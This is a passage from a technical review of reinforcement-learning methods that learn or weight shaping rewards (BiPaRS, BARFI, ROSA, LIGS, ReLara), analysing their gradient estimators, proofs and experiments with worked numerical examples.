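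The incremental method of Hu and colleagues makes the same assumption without any decay. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the exact derivative for several updates that share one set of outer parameters. This derivative multiplies the effect of each update by I plus α times the Hessian, once for every later update. Unrolling the recursion for h gives the same expression if φ stays fixed. In BiPaRS, φ changes every round, so h adds up the effects of different past weights as though they were all the current one.

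Carrying the derivative forward also misses the weights' effect on the data. Earlier weights changed earlier policies, which changed the states the agent visited and so the samples used in later updates. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, call the missing term the sampling correction and note that most meta-gradient algorithms omit it. The one-step estimate doesn't need this correction, because the policy that collected its training batch counts as fixed. The incremental version needs the correction but omits it by treating past batches as given.

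Adding the correction would not be a clear improvement. Vuorio and colleagues found that it led to better solutions but made the gradient noisier, and that the noise grows with the training batch size. They also found that the Hessian of the sampled update, which Hu and colleagues' formula uses, is the correct one. Several earlier papers had recommended the Hessian of the expected reward, which adds bias.

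### Which estimator to prefer

Hu and colleagues present their estimators as different compromises between accuracy and computation. They detail how much computation each one needs but do not measure how accurate its gradients are. One referee complained that the experiments barely distinguish the three methods and that the paper gives little insight into when to prefer one over another, and also wondered about the variance of the incremental version. Another called explicit mapping somewhat ad hoc and thought that presenting three algorithms blurred the paper's message. The meta-reviewer was still favourable overall and wrote that the experiments clearly show the method working as intended.

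Later work on similar gradients partly answers the question about variance. In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the game Snake while a meta-gradient tuned four settings of the learning algorithm. Computing the gradient by looking ahead 1, 3, 5 or 10 policy updates gave final scores of 85, 114, 97 and 86, compared with 67 for fixed settings. The standard deviation of the gradient kept rising as they looked further ahead, reaching 4.6 times its one-update value at three updates, 8.6 times at five and 23.5 times at ten.

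Looking further ahead did give a better gradient on average. In a simpler task, where Bonnet and colleagues could average 256 estimates at every step, it led to faster learning. In Snake, averaging the estimates for one, two and three updates, with more weight on the shorter ones, gave a score of 115 with only 1.7 times the noise of the one-step gradient. The Snake results come from three runs per setting, and the one-step scores varied widely between runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The incremental method looks back over past updates instead of ahead, but it also passes the derivative through a chain of noisy updates, so it probably faces the same trade-off.

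A weight function that varies by state has many more parameters than the four settings in Snake. Vuorio and colleagues tested several estimators over long training runs and concluded that none was good enough to train complex outer parameters. Their result is discouraging for solving the full two-level problem this way, but BiPaRS only tries to improve the weights during training.

On these arguments, meta-gradient learning looks like the sensible default. It needs only slightly more computation than explicit mapping, and it measures an effect of the weights on training. The incremental version is preferable only if its extra information is worth the noise, and Hu and colleagues' paper doesn't settle whether it is.

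### Why the weight does not stop at zero

In the small task, the shaping reward is purely misleading, and one might expect the outer loop to lower its weight to zero and leave it there. The one-step gradient does something else. Multiplying the two rates from before gives

dJ/dz = −α · p′(1−p′) · p(1−p)

The probabilities p and p′ lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is negative for every z. From θ = 0 with α = 1, the slope is −0.062 at both z = 0 and z = 2, and −0.059 at z = −1. The outer loop therefore keeps lowering the weight even after it passes zero, though more and more slowly once the policy gives one action a probability close to 1 and the product of probabilities becomes tiny.

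The reason is that a negative weight speeds up learning. At z = 0, the modified rewards of A and B differ by 1, and one update raises θ by 0.25. At z = −1, B's modified reward is −1, so the difference is 2 and the same update raises θ by 0.5. If the two-level problem were solved exactly, both weights would do equally well, because a fully trained policy picks A for any z below 1. The one-step gradient depends on the policy's performance after a single update, when a larger difference between the actions still helps. It therefore pushes z past 0, where the shaping reward is switched off, to negative values, which invert it.

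The same calculation applies to good advice. If the shaping reward of 1 went to A instead of B, the slope would be positive for every z, and the weight would grow without limit. The outer objective of BiPaRS does not penalise large weights. *MetaOPD* adds a regularizer, a term in the outer objective that depends directly on the weights. A penalty proportional to z² would keep the weight in the small task bounded, but the weight would settle slightly below zero, because at zero the penalty has no slope to oppose the gradient.

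Inverting a shaping reward is often useful, because a designer who gets the sign wrong has still identified which actions matter. In one cart-pole test, Hu and colleagues used a shaping reward that penalised the pushes that straighten the pole. A referee objected to calling this reward harmful, since it contained a useful signal and just needed inverting.

The simplest way to switch off misleading shaping is to prevent the weight from falling below zero by clipping it. In the small task, the weight would then fall from 2 to 0 and stay there, because the gradient keeps pushing it down. The agent would learn from the true reward alone, without the extra speed that an inverted bonus provides. Clipping would also leave a positive weight on any shaping reward that speeds up learning, so it would not by itself stop that weight from growing too large.

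If a network computes the weights and the program replaces every negative output with zero, the derivative of the clipped weight is zero in those states. The outer loop then gets no gradient from them, even if the shaping reward becomes helpful there later in training. A clipped weight can recover only if updates for other states happen to raise the network's output there.

Hu and colleagues left the weights unrestricted in the cart-pole experiments and limited them to between −1 and 1 for the simulated robots. The limits allow a weight to fully invert the designer's shaping reward but not to increase its magnitude.

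## Computing the weight gradient at a trained policy

BiPaRS computes its meta-gradients by following the policy through individual updates. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) introduces BARFI, short for behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization. BARFI computes how a slight change in the reward would change the policy the agent ends up with if it trains until its policy stops changing. This is an implicit gradient, which needs no record of the updates.

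### A reward with three learned terms

The inner loop of BARFI trains the policy on

r̃(s,a) = φ₁(s,a) + φ₂(s) · r(s,a) + φ₃(s) · f(s,a)

and the outer loop learns all three functions. φ₃ is the shaping weight, which can shrink, switch off or invert the designer's advice. φ₂ does the same to the true reward. It can amplify the true reward where the advice would otherwise drown it out, but it can also hide it from the policy. The outer loop still scores the policy by the unweighted r. φ₁ is a reward that the algorithm invents, like the intrinsic reward of Zheng and colleagues.

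Bahrpeyma describes BARFI as extending the optimisation from shaping weights to the reward function itself. This description fits mainly because of φ₁, which can change the reward even in states where f is zero and BiPaRS's weights have no effect. If φ₁ can vary freely by state and action, it can produce any reward function on its own.

This makes the shaping weight harder to interpret. Suppose f gives a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the central square of a grid. Setting φ₃ to 0 there removes the bonus, but so does leaving φ₃ at 1 and setting φ₁ to −50. The agent trains on the same reward either way, so a φ₃ of 1 doesn't necessarily mean the agent is following the advice.

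Gupta and colleagues used narrower versions in their experiments. In the three small tasks, φ₁ depended on the state alone. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, φ₁ and φ₃ were single numbers and the true reward kept a weight of 1, so the algorithm learned one global shaping weight.

Another reason they abandoned potential-based shaping is that, as they prove, it leaves the expected update of a basic policy-gradient method unchanged for any potential Φ. The shift of −Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it averages out. It still affects the noise in the update, and a Φ that is too optimistic increases that noise.

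A freely learned reward can even compensate for flaws in the learning algorithm. Many policy-gradient implementations don't discount later visits, which biases the update. Gupta and colleagues prove that some reward function makes the biased update equal the correct one. That reward is built from the action values Q, though, so the proof doesn't show that the outer loop will find it.

### A penalty on looking far ahead

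With an exact inner loop, using good advice and ignoring it get the same outer score. To break the tie, Gupta and colleagues let the outer loop choose the inner loop's discount factor as well, written γ̃ here, and charge for it:

maximise over φ and γ̃: J(θ*(φ,γ̃)) − λγ̃

A low γ̃ makes the agent short-sighted. It can still earn a high true reward if r̃ gives early feedback on which actions are good, so the penalty favours rewards that give this feedback.

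If an agent starts 20 steps from a goal with a reward of 1 and γ̃ = 0.5, the goal is worth about 0.000002 at the start. A perfect planner would still head for it, but a learner working from noisy samples would hardly detect so small a value. With γ̃ = 0, the true reward affects only the last step. If the designer adds 0.1 for each step toward the goal and subtracts 0.1 for each step away, even an agent with γ̃ = 0 goes straight to the goal. A reward of −1 on every step before the goal is just as frequent, but it doesn't help a short-sighted agent tell actions apart. Gupta and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they don't simply penalise sparse rewards.

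The penalty favours informative rewards from any source, including φ₁, not just the designer's advice. It can also conflict with maximising the true reward. In the mountain-car task, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the true reward for success is 1 and the selected λ was 0.25. With the linear penalty above, lowering γ̃ from 0.99 to zero would offset the loss of almost a quarter of that reward in the outer loop's objective. The appendix squares γ̃ instead, which weakens the penalty. Gupta and colleagues report that γ̃ fell during training in the small tasks, but they kept it fixed for HalfCheetah.

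### Differentiating the condition for convergence

The gradient starts from the inner loop's update. With g(s,a) again standing for ∇θ log π(a|s), its expected value is

Δ(θ,φ) = E[Σₜ g(sₜ,aₜ) · Σⱼ γ̃^(j−t) · r̃(sⱼ,aⱼ)]

where j runs from t to the end of the episode. When training has converged, the update is zero:

Δ(θ*(φ),φ) = 0

If φ changes slightly and the policy trains to convergence again, the update is zero at the new parameters too. The total derivative of Δ with respect to φ must therefore also be zero:

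∂Δ/∂φ + H · dθ*/dφ = 0, where H = ∂Δ/∂θ

Solving for the policy's response and applying the chain rule gives the outer gradient:

dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹ · ∂Δ/∂φ

∇φ J = −∇θJ · H⁻¹ · ∂Δ/∂φ

The term ∂Δ/∂φ, which also appears in the one-step meta-gradient multiplied by the step size α, measures how hard a change in the weights pushes on the policy. The Hessian H measures how quickly resistance builds as the policy moves. Dividing the first by the second gives how far the policy moves before push and resistance balance, just as dividing a force by a spring's stiffness gives the stretch. None of these terms depends on how the policy reached θ*, so the program doesn't have to store earlier updates.

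### The two-action task with entropy

In the two-action task of the previous section, the policy picks A with probability p = σ(θ), and B carries a misleading bonus with weight z. If the policy trains on reward alone, its update is never exactly zero unless z = 1, so θ keeps growing or shrinking forever. In the limit, the true reward J is a step function of z that drops from 1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat on either side.

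An entropy bonus removes the step. Entropy is a measure of randomness, highest when both actions are equally likely. If the inner loop adds τ times the entropy to its objective, where τ is called the temperature, the update becomes p(1−p)(1−z−τθ). It is zero at θ = (1−z)/τ, so

p = σ((1−z)/τ)

At that point ∂Δ/∂z is −p(1−p) and H is −τp(1−p). The formula gives dθ*/dz = −1/τ, and since J = p,

dJ/dz = −p(1−p)/τ

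| Weight z | p at τ = 0.1 | Slope at τ = 0.1 | p at τ = 1 | Slope at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | −0.00045 | 0.73 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | −0.00045 | 0.27 | −0.20 |

At the low temperature, the slope is steep where the two actions tie but almost zero at z = 2, where a large gradient would be most useful. With plain gradient steps of size 1, lowering z from 2 to 1 takes about 220 steps. Starting from z = 3, it would take almost five million. An optimizer that rescales small gradients helps only if the agent can measure them, which is hard at z = 2 because the trained policy picks A only about once in 22,000 attempts. The one-step meta-gradient at the same weight was −0.062 because the policy still gave both actions substantial probability. Waiting for convergence can therefore make a strongly misleading reward harder to correct.

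A higher temperature keeps the slope usable but leaves the policy partly random. With τ = 1 and the shaping reward switched off, the agent picks the wrong action 27 percent of the time. The outer loop can reduce this error by inverting the bonus. For example, z = −3 raises p to 0.98. The slope is negative for every z at either temperature, so the weight again doesn't settle at zero.

In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) lower the temperature gradually during training. They prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point of the original problem without entropy, where the outer gradient is zero. However, the bound on the amount of data needed is much larger. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 1,000, compared with 8 at a fixed temperature. They also found that a fixed temperature generally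 leads to worse solutions of the original problem.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the flat regions and sudden jumps, and suggest adding either an entropy bonus or a penalty on the squared policy parameters. However, the setting they selected for mountain car had no policy regularisation.

### Replacing the inverse with a short sum

For a policy with 10,000 parameters, inverting H exactly takes on the order of a trillion operations. BARFI uses an approximation that Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, applied to large neural networks. It rests on the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series. At a maximum the curvature is downward, so let M = −H, whose eigenvalues are then positive. For a small enough scaling factor η,

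M⁻¹ = η · [I + (I − ηM) + (I − ηM)² + …]

The algorithm starts with the vector v = ∇θJ, repeatedly multiplies it by I − ηM without building M, and adds up the results. Each multiplication needs only the product of H and v, which standard software computes by differentiating the number Δ · v with respect to θ. Computation per term and total memory therefore grow linearly with the number of parameters.

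The pseudo-code in Gupta and colleagues' appendix applies the series to H itself, which would make the series diverge at a maximum, and omits the minus sign from the gradient formula. The two errors nearly cancel when η is small and the series has few terms.

In all four tasks, Gupta and colleagues chose a series that stops at the fifth power, so it has six terms. Their experiments used an η of 0.0005 or 0.001. For a curvature of 0.5, the correct inverse is 2. The six terms add up to 1.97 when η is 1, but only 0.003 when η is 0.0005. At 0.0005, coming within 10 percent of the correct inverse would take about 9,200 terms.

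With a single parameter, the error affects only the length of the step, which the optimizer rescales anyway. With many parameters, it also affects the direction, because the true inverse gives extra weight to directions in which the policy moves easily, while the short sum weights nearly all directions equally. The sum would be more accurate if the curvatures were in the hundreds, as they might be in the grid task, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 100.

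Lorraine and colleagues prove that truncating the series after a given number of terms is the same as differentiating through that many gradient steps, starting from the trained policy. BARFI's gradient is therefore equivalent to differentiating through six very small steps. When those steps barely change the policy, the result is close to a one-step meta-gradient.

The series also diverges if η is too large, so η needs careful tuning. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) lists numerical instability as a drawback of the series, but Lorraine and colleagues found the series more stable than conjugate gradients, the usual alternative.

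Some methods avoid the policy Hessian. Zeng and colleagues replace the convergence condition with a penalty that needs only first derivatives, because second derivatives are hard to estimate from an agent's experience. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, use the fact that, with an entropy bonus, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q̃/τ). The policy's derivative then follows from the derivative of the optimal values, which they compute by inverting the matrix I − γP, where P contains the policy's transition probabilities. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1. Their derivation covers tasks with finitely many states and actions.

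### One round of training

BARFI begins with a warm-up on naive addition. In the grid task, the agent collects 150 episodes and then makes 165 policy updates on them before the outer loop changes any weight. Each later round goes as follows:

1. Run the policy for three new episodes and use the true reward to estimate ∇θJ.
2. Estimate the policy's response from stored episodes, then update the reward function and γ̃.
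3. Add the new episodes to the store and make 15 policy updates on stored data, starting from the current policy.

Starting from the current policy, called a warm start, saves computation if a small change in the reward changes the best policy only slightly, which is another reason to smooth the inner problem. Unlike BiPaRS, BARFI doesn't need a separate run for the inner loop, but most of its stored data come from older policies, and the update doesn't correct for the difference.

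Reusing old data also changes the policy the inner loop converges to. Suppose the store for the two-action task contains A and B equally often. Without an entropy bonus, the update on this fixed data becomes zero at p = 1/(1+z), so at z = 2 the policy still picks A a third of the time. The slope of J there is −0.11, whereas the exact solution lies in a region where J is almost flat. Old data may therefore help the outer loop recover from the warm-up, but the inner loop no longer solves the stated problem.

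The derivation assumes that the inner loop converges and that H has an inverse. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of updates may not reach convergence. They cite *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) for a bound on the resulting error, but the bound holds only if the inner loop comes within a given distance of its solution. The algorithm does not check whether 15 updates are enough. The assumption of convergence remains common. For example, *From Data to Rewards* (2025), which also differentiates through learned reward parameters, calls convergence plausible with modern optimizers.

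Because BARFI uses warm starts, it fits the weights to one policy with a particular training history, and a new policy trained on the final weights might behave differently. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) shows that warm starts are equivalent to retraining from scratch if the inner problem is strongly convex, roughly meaning bowl-shaped with a single solution. Yang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is not convex, even with regularisation. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023), summarising this line of work, reports that warm starts lead to overfitting.

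### The case against short meta-gradients

Gupta and colleagues object that most earlier methods differentiate through only one or a few policy updates, which are a poor guide to where training will end. Differentiating through more updates requires storing them all, so memory and computation grow with the length of the inner loop.

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) tuned learning rates by looking ahead a limited number of steps. Even when they looked 100 steps ahead, the chosen rates were too small by several orders of magnitude. A small learning rate reduces noise immediately, while the benefit of a larger one takes longer to appear. Shaping weights differ from learning rates, but their benefits can also be delayed.

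The objection is a sound argument for the exact implicit gradient, but a weaker one for BARFI as implemented, because a six-term series also has a short horizon. BARFI clearly saves memory, and it computes its gradient at a policy that has had 15 updates to respond to the latest weights.

Lorraine and colleagues compared the two approaches in image classification by tuning a 6,659-parameter network that altered the training images. Test accuracy was 92.6 percent without tuning and 94.1 percent when they replaced the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to a one-step gradient. Three Neumann terms gave 94.6 percent, and three unrolled steps gave 94.7 percent. Most of the gain came from the first step, and the implicit version matched the unrolled one with less memory. In few-shot learning, where a model adapts to a new task from a handful of examples, *Binomial Gradient-Based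 Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes implicit gradients as less stable than truncated ones because the iterative solver adds errors.

Gupta and colleagues also built an unrolled version of BARFI, which also learned successfully on HalfCheetah. That comparison therefore supports the implicit gradient mainly because it uses fewer computational resources.

Their ablations use the grid task with a misleading bonus for the central squares, with 50 runs per setting. The step sizes for the policy and the reward function mattered most. The strength of regularisation made little difference, except that a larger penalty on γ̃ seemed to help. They recommend five Neumann steps, but tried only 1, 3 and 5. They also tried between 1 and 15 policy updates per round and selected 15 for every task. Both choices are the largest values tested, so more steps or more updates might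 have done better. The ablation can't isolate the effect of the number of policy updates, because they always set it to five times the number of new episodes.

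## Two-player methods that decide when to add shaping

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROSA (Reinforcement Learning Optimising Shaping Algorithm), which uses two reinforcement learning agents. The Controller learns the task, and the Shaper decides in each state whether to add a shaping reward and how large to make it. The Shaper learns when to intervene by trial and error, whereas BiPaRS and BARFI estimate a gradient for the shaping.

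In ROSA, the Shaper builds its shaping reward from scratch, so there is no human-designed f to weight, switch off or invert. Mguni and colleagues present this as an advantage over BiPaRS, which they say needs a useful shaping reward to start with. The comparison is a little unfair, because BiPaRS can also benefit from a reward with the wrong sign by inverting it. ROSA's on/off switch is still the most direct attempt to learn which states should have shaping.

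### One step of the game

The two agents play a Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several agents with separate objectives. A time step goes as follows:

1. Both agents observe the state.
2. The Controller picks an action from its policy.
3. The Shaper's switching policy turns the shaping on or off.
4. If the shaping is off, the Controller receives only the true reward r. If it is on, a second Shaper policy picks a number b, and the Controller receives r + F, where F depends on b and on the Shaper's previous number.
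5. The environment moves to the next state, which depends on the Controller's action but not on the Shaper's.

Let Iₜ be 1 when the shaping is on and 0 when it is off. The Controller maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + Iₜ · Fₜ)]

and the Shaper maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + Iₜ · Fₜ − cₜ + L(sₜ))]

The cost cₜ is 1 (smaller in the experiments) at each step where the shaping turns on and 0 otherwise. L is a bonus for states the Controller has rarely visited, and it shrinks as visits increase. One version of L comes from random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states. Only the Shaper receives this bonus, so novelty affects the Controller only through the shaping.

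A switching control is a policy that turns an intervention on and off and is penalized for each activation. The penalty is meant to make the Shaper selective about when it adds shaping rewards. Mguni and colleagues also argue that the Shaper learns faster than the Controller because it makes only a yes-or-no decision in each state. This can't fully explain ROSA's results, because the Controller also has only two actions in cart-pole.

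The paper describes the available values of b inconsistently, as a range of integers in some places and as a single value in others. With a single value, which Mguni and colleagues say worked better, the Shaper learns only when to turn shaping on. The Shaper doesn't choose when shaping stops, because it ends at each following step with a fixed probability. The candidate probabilities ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, so an activation lasts between one and two steps on average.

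### Why the shaping cancels

The shaping reward is

Fₜ = bₜ − bₜ₋₁/γ

Multiplying by the discount γᵗ gives γᵗbₜ − γᵗ⁻¹bₜ₋₁, so everything between the first and the last number cancels, as in potential-based shaping. With γ = 0.9 and Shaper numbers 0, 2, 2 and 0:

| Step | Shaper's number b | Shaping reward F | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
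| 3 | 0 | −2.22 | −1.62 |

The last column adds up to zero. The shaping adds to the Controller's reward at step 1, and by step 3 it has subtracted a larger amount, which equals the addition once discounted.

The shaping rewards cancel only if the Shaper's number counts as zero just before an activation starts and is zero when the activation ends. If the episode in the example stopped after step 2, the Controller would keep the extra 1.62 and could learn to end episodes at such moments. The final shaping reward, which offsets the earlier ones, must also be added before the switch turns shaping off. The paper's definitions set Iₜ to 0 at the step where the shaping ends, which would remove that final reward, but the proof includes it in the sum.

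Mguni and colleagues require b to be zero at both the first and the last step of an activation and say that this is easy to ensure in code. But if an activation ended after one step, b would then be zero throughout, and the activation would add no shaping reward. With their termination probabilities, that would happen in 50 to 95 percent of activations.

The pseudo-code in the appendix does not enforce the condition. It has other departures from the proof too:

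- It computes F as 0.95b′ − b, where b′ is the Shaper's number in the next state, but it discounts returns with γ = 0.99. This is the same as using the correct form, 0.99b′ − b, and charging the Controller an extra 0.04b′ at every active step. If b stays at 1 for a very long activation, the shaping adds up to −5 instead of −1.
- It standardises the rewards and clips them to between −1 and 1. Ignoring discounting, the Shaper numbers 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 produce rewards of 3, −1, −1 and −1, which cancel. After clipping they are 1, −1, −1 and −1, and the Controller ends up 2 short.

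These discrepancies may matter little in practice, but they mean the proof of policy preservation doesn't cover the program as written. Bahrpeyma also counts reward normalisation among the parts of modern training that can undermine guarantees for shaping.

### What the proofs establish

With the right boundary conditions, ROSA preserves the Controller's optimal policies whatever the Shaper does, because the shaping adds nothing to the total return along any path. Partway through an activation, the remaining shaping rewards still change the return, but by the same amount whichever action the Controller takes next, so the ranking of its actions doesn't change.

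The convergence proof is weaker. It covers a form of Q-learning that estimates the value of each action with a table or a linear approximation, but the experiments use neural networks trained with PPO. One lemma bounds the difference between activating shaping and not activating it by a quantity that can be zero, even though activation carries a penalty. This bound is false as stated, but a standard inequality for maxima can replace it.

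The proof that the two agents in effect share one objective has a more serious gap in its treatment of the switching cost. It treats the total number of activations, K, as a constant. Mguni and colleagues assume that K is finite for every policy, but it can still differ between policies, and the Shaper's role is to choose how often to activate. The proof also puts the total cost at K/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a single activation would then cost 100, whereas its cost in the objective is at most 1.

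They also claim that after some finite number of updates, the Controller always performs at least as well as it would have without the Shaper. They argue that the two learners approach the same limit, so the difference between them eventually falls below any chosen ε, and conclude that from some update on the difference is exactly zero. That doesn't follow, because a smaller ε may require more updates. Suppose the return after m updates is 1 − 1/m without the Shaper and 1 − 2/m with it. Both approach 1, but the return with the Shaper is lower at every update. The paper's proven results therefore don't rule out ROSA slowing learning indefinitely.

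### What the Shaper gains by acting

For any fixed Controller policy, good or bad, the Shaper's best policy is never to activate. The Shaper can't affect which states come next, so its choices change neither the true rewards nor the visits that determine its novelty bonus. The shaping rewards sum to zero, so the only part of its objective that depends on its choices is the switching cost, which it avoids by staying inactive.

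In an equilibrium of the game, neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy, so the Shaper is off in every equilibrium, with or without the bonus. Mguni and colleagues' rule for the optimal Shaper implies the same result. Under this rule, the Shaper activates in states where activating is worth at least as much as not activating. If activating only lowers the Shaper's return, no state meets this condition.

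Shaping can help only by changing what the Controller learns, which the formal game leaves out. BiPaRS measures this effect through its meta-gradient, but ROSA trains its Shaper with PPO on stretches of 128 steps, during which the Controller's policy doesn't change. The returns that follow an activation therefore contain almost no information about how it later changed the Controller. With exact cancellation, the Shaper should mostly learn that activations are penalized. Where cancellation is incomplete, the Shaper can instead increase its own return by collecting the remainder of F, which is part of its objective.

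ROSA does save data. Both agents learn from the same experience, so it doesn't need the second run that BiPaRS makes in every round.

### Mazes and games

In the experiments, the Shaper does add rewards, often in sensible places. One maze has an easily reached goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1. During training, arrivals at the lesser goal began to fall and arrivals at the better one began to rise, and a map shows shaping rewards along the path to the better goal. A version without the switch, in which the Shaper had to add rewards in every state, needed almost 50,000 more steps than ROSA to reach an average return of 0.5. In another maze, where a gateway connects two rooms, ROSA concentrated its shaping around the gateway and solved the maze, while the other methods failed.

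The Red-Herring Maze experiment comes closest to testing whether a learner can ignore misleading shaping. A large part of the maze contains no true reward but is unexplored, so it attracts any agent that receives a novelty bonus. An RND agent, which adds the bonus directly to its own reward, used its bonuses on exploring this region. ROSA learned to ignore the region and outperformed all the other methods. However, the misleading signal was novelty, which ROSA's Controller never received directly, so the experiment doesn't show that the Shaper could detect a mistake in a designer's reward.

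Mguni and colleagues then tested ROSA on sparse cart-pole, the Atari games Gravitar and Solaris, and Super Mario. ROSA clearly beat the best competitor on cart-pole and Gravitar and roughly matched it on Solaris and Super Mario. They compared ROSA with BiPaRS only on cart-pole, because no hand-made shaping reward was available for the other tasks. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether learning to build a shaping reward is generally better than learning to weight an existing one.

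In an ablation on a 25-by-25 grid, ROSA did best with the RND bonus, less well with a bonus based on simple visit counts, and still beat plain PPO with no bonus. The last result makes the Shaper's role harder to explain, because a Shaper without a bonus would have no reason to act if the shaping cancelled exactly. The benefit may come from shaping that fails to cancel, or from disturbances to the Controller's rewards before the Shaper has learned not to act. The ROSA ablations remove the bonus or the switch but don't include a Shaper that switches at random, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

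ROSA is also sensitive to the switching cost, and worked well only when it was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per activation (written in the paper as a reward of −0.1 to −0.01). A lower cost makes the Shaper less selective, and a higher one can prevent useful shaping. Mguni and colleagues say the cost has to be tuned for each environment and leave a method for setting it to future work. Their candidate values for four other settings give 480 combinations. With ROSA, the designer does not have to write a shaping reward, but someone still has to tune these settings.

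### LIGS: shaping for a team

*LIGS* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) applies the same design to a team of agents that share one reward. The second player, here called the Generator, adds switched rewards of the same form, and in the experiments it has only one possible action. Its novelty bonus depends on the agents' joint action as well as the state, because a team may need to find a combination of actions that no member can find alone.

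In one foraging task, agents earn a reward only if they all collect an apple together, and an agent that tries alone is penalized. The Generator activated rewards near the apple only when both agents were within two cells of it. Shaping needs to depend on the situation here, because the same reward would have drawn a lone agent into the penalty. In a task with sparse rewards, however, plain MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO that LIGS builds on, also performed well. LIGS had higher win rates than its competitors on all five maps tested in the strategy game StarCraft II, based on three runs per method. Mguni and colleagues report that ablations showed the switching mechanism was necessary, which is some evidence against the idea that any disturbance of the rewards would be enough.

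Policy preservation doesn't stop a team of agents from settling on a poor joint policy. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and they earn 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right and nothing otherwise. When both go left, neither can gain by switching alone, so the team can get stuck there. Shaping that cancels doesn't change this. The *LIGS* paper claims that every stable point of its game solves the team's task, but both agents going left, with the Generator off, is a stable point that earns half of what is possible. *LIGS* may steer a team away from such points in practice, as its experiments suggest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *ARMS* (2026), a more recent method for automatic team shaping with sparse rewards, acknowledges that shaping may change the learned policy.

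### A reward agent without a switch

Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, keep the two agents and drop both the switch and the cancelling form. In their method, ReLara, a reward agent observes each state and action and suggests a reward u(s,a). The policy agent trains on

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · u(s,a)

where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Values of 0.2 or 0.3 often worked best. Unlike BiPaRS, ReLara learns the shaping reward and fixes its weight. The suggestions can change which policy is optimal, and nothing forces them to fade.

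The reward agent's objective contains only the true reward, as in BiPaRS, so the rewards it suggests don't add directly to its own return. In ROSA, the shaping rewards can add to the Shaper's return when they fail to cancel. Ma and colleagues also include the learning process in their formal model by making the policy agent's parameters part of the reward agent's state, so a suggestion can in principle be credited for improving the policy.

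The algorithm makes little use of this. It stores each suggestion to train the reward agent, but it updates the policy agent using new suggestions from the reward agent. The stored suggestions never affect the policy, so the rewards that follow them provide almost no evidence of whether they were good. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence.

ReLara had the highest average return on eight of ten simulated control tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On a task where a four-legged robot must crawl a certain distance, it averaged 67.8, compared with 9.6 for soft actor-critic, the algorithm it uses to train its policy. Part of this gain probably comes from exploration. The reward agent starts with random suggestions, which push the policy in many directions, and it helped more in the first half of training than in the second. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive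 Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which presents a competing method, also describes ReLara as exploring by perturbing the rewards, and reports that it needs more iterations to converge.

In these tests, ROSA scored below plain PPO on six of the ten tasks and above it on three. When a robot arm had to touch a random target, PPO averaged 110 and ROSA 0.27. These are a competitor's results, and ROSA is sensitive to its switching cost, so poor tuning may explain some of the gap. Even so, they cast doubt on the claim that the Shaper never reduces the Controller's return, at least within a realistic amount of training. Both ROSA agents are rewarded for a high true return, so Ma and colleagues are also wrong to describe ROSA as a zero-sum game.

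Ma and colleagues warn that ReLara may be redundant or even harmful when the task already has a dense, informative reward. A designer's shaping reward often provides such a reward, so ReLara is poorly suited to using fallible advice.

### Could a second player control human advice?

No published two-player method appears to give the second agent control over a human-supplied shaping reward. *ORSO* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes close, since it chooses among candidate shaping rewards during training. But it selects whole reward functions, so it can't apply a designer's shaping reward in one state and ignore it in another.

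Adapting ROSA would take more than replacing F with the designer's f. The Shaper's objective includes the shaping reward, which is harmless only if that reward cancels. An ordinary f doesn't cancel, so the Shaper would earn more by leaving a misleading bonus on. In the bicycle example, it would also receive the bonus for every lap. To prevent this, its objective would have to include only the true reward and the switching cost. If the designer's advice took the form of a potential, the switch could serve as the weight inside it, as in the construction discussed earlier. In either case, the Shaper would still need a way to find out how its choices affect the Controller's later learning.

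## Experiments with misleading shaping rewards

The papers that introduced BiPaRS and BARFI both test their methods on deliberately misleading shaping rewards. Some of these rewards have the wrong sign in every state, some are wrong only in part of the task, one is random, and others reward something that competes with the task. These cases test different abilities, because a learner can correct a reward with the wrong sign by giving it a negative weight, but the best it can do with a random reward is ignore it by setting its weight to zero.

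### Wrong sign in every state

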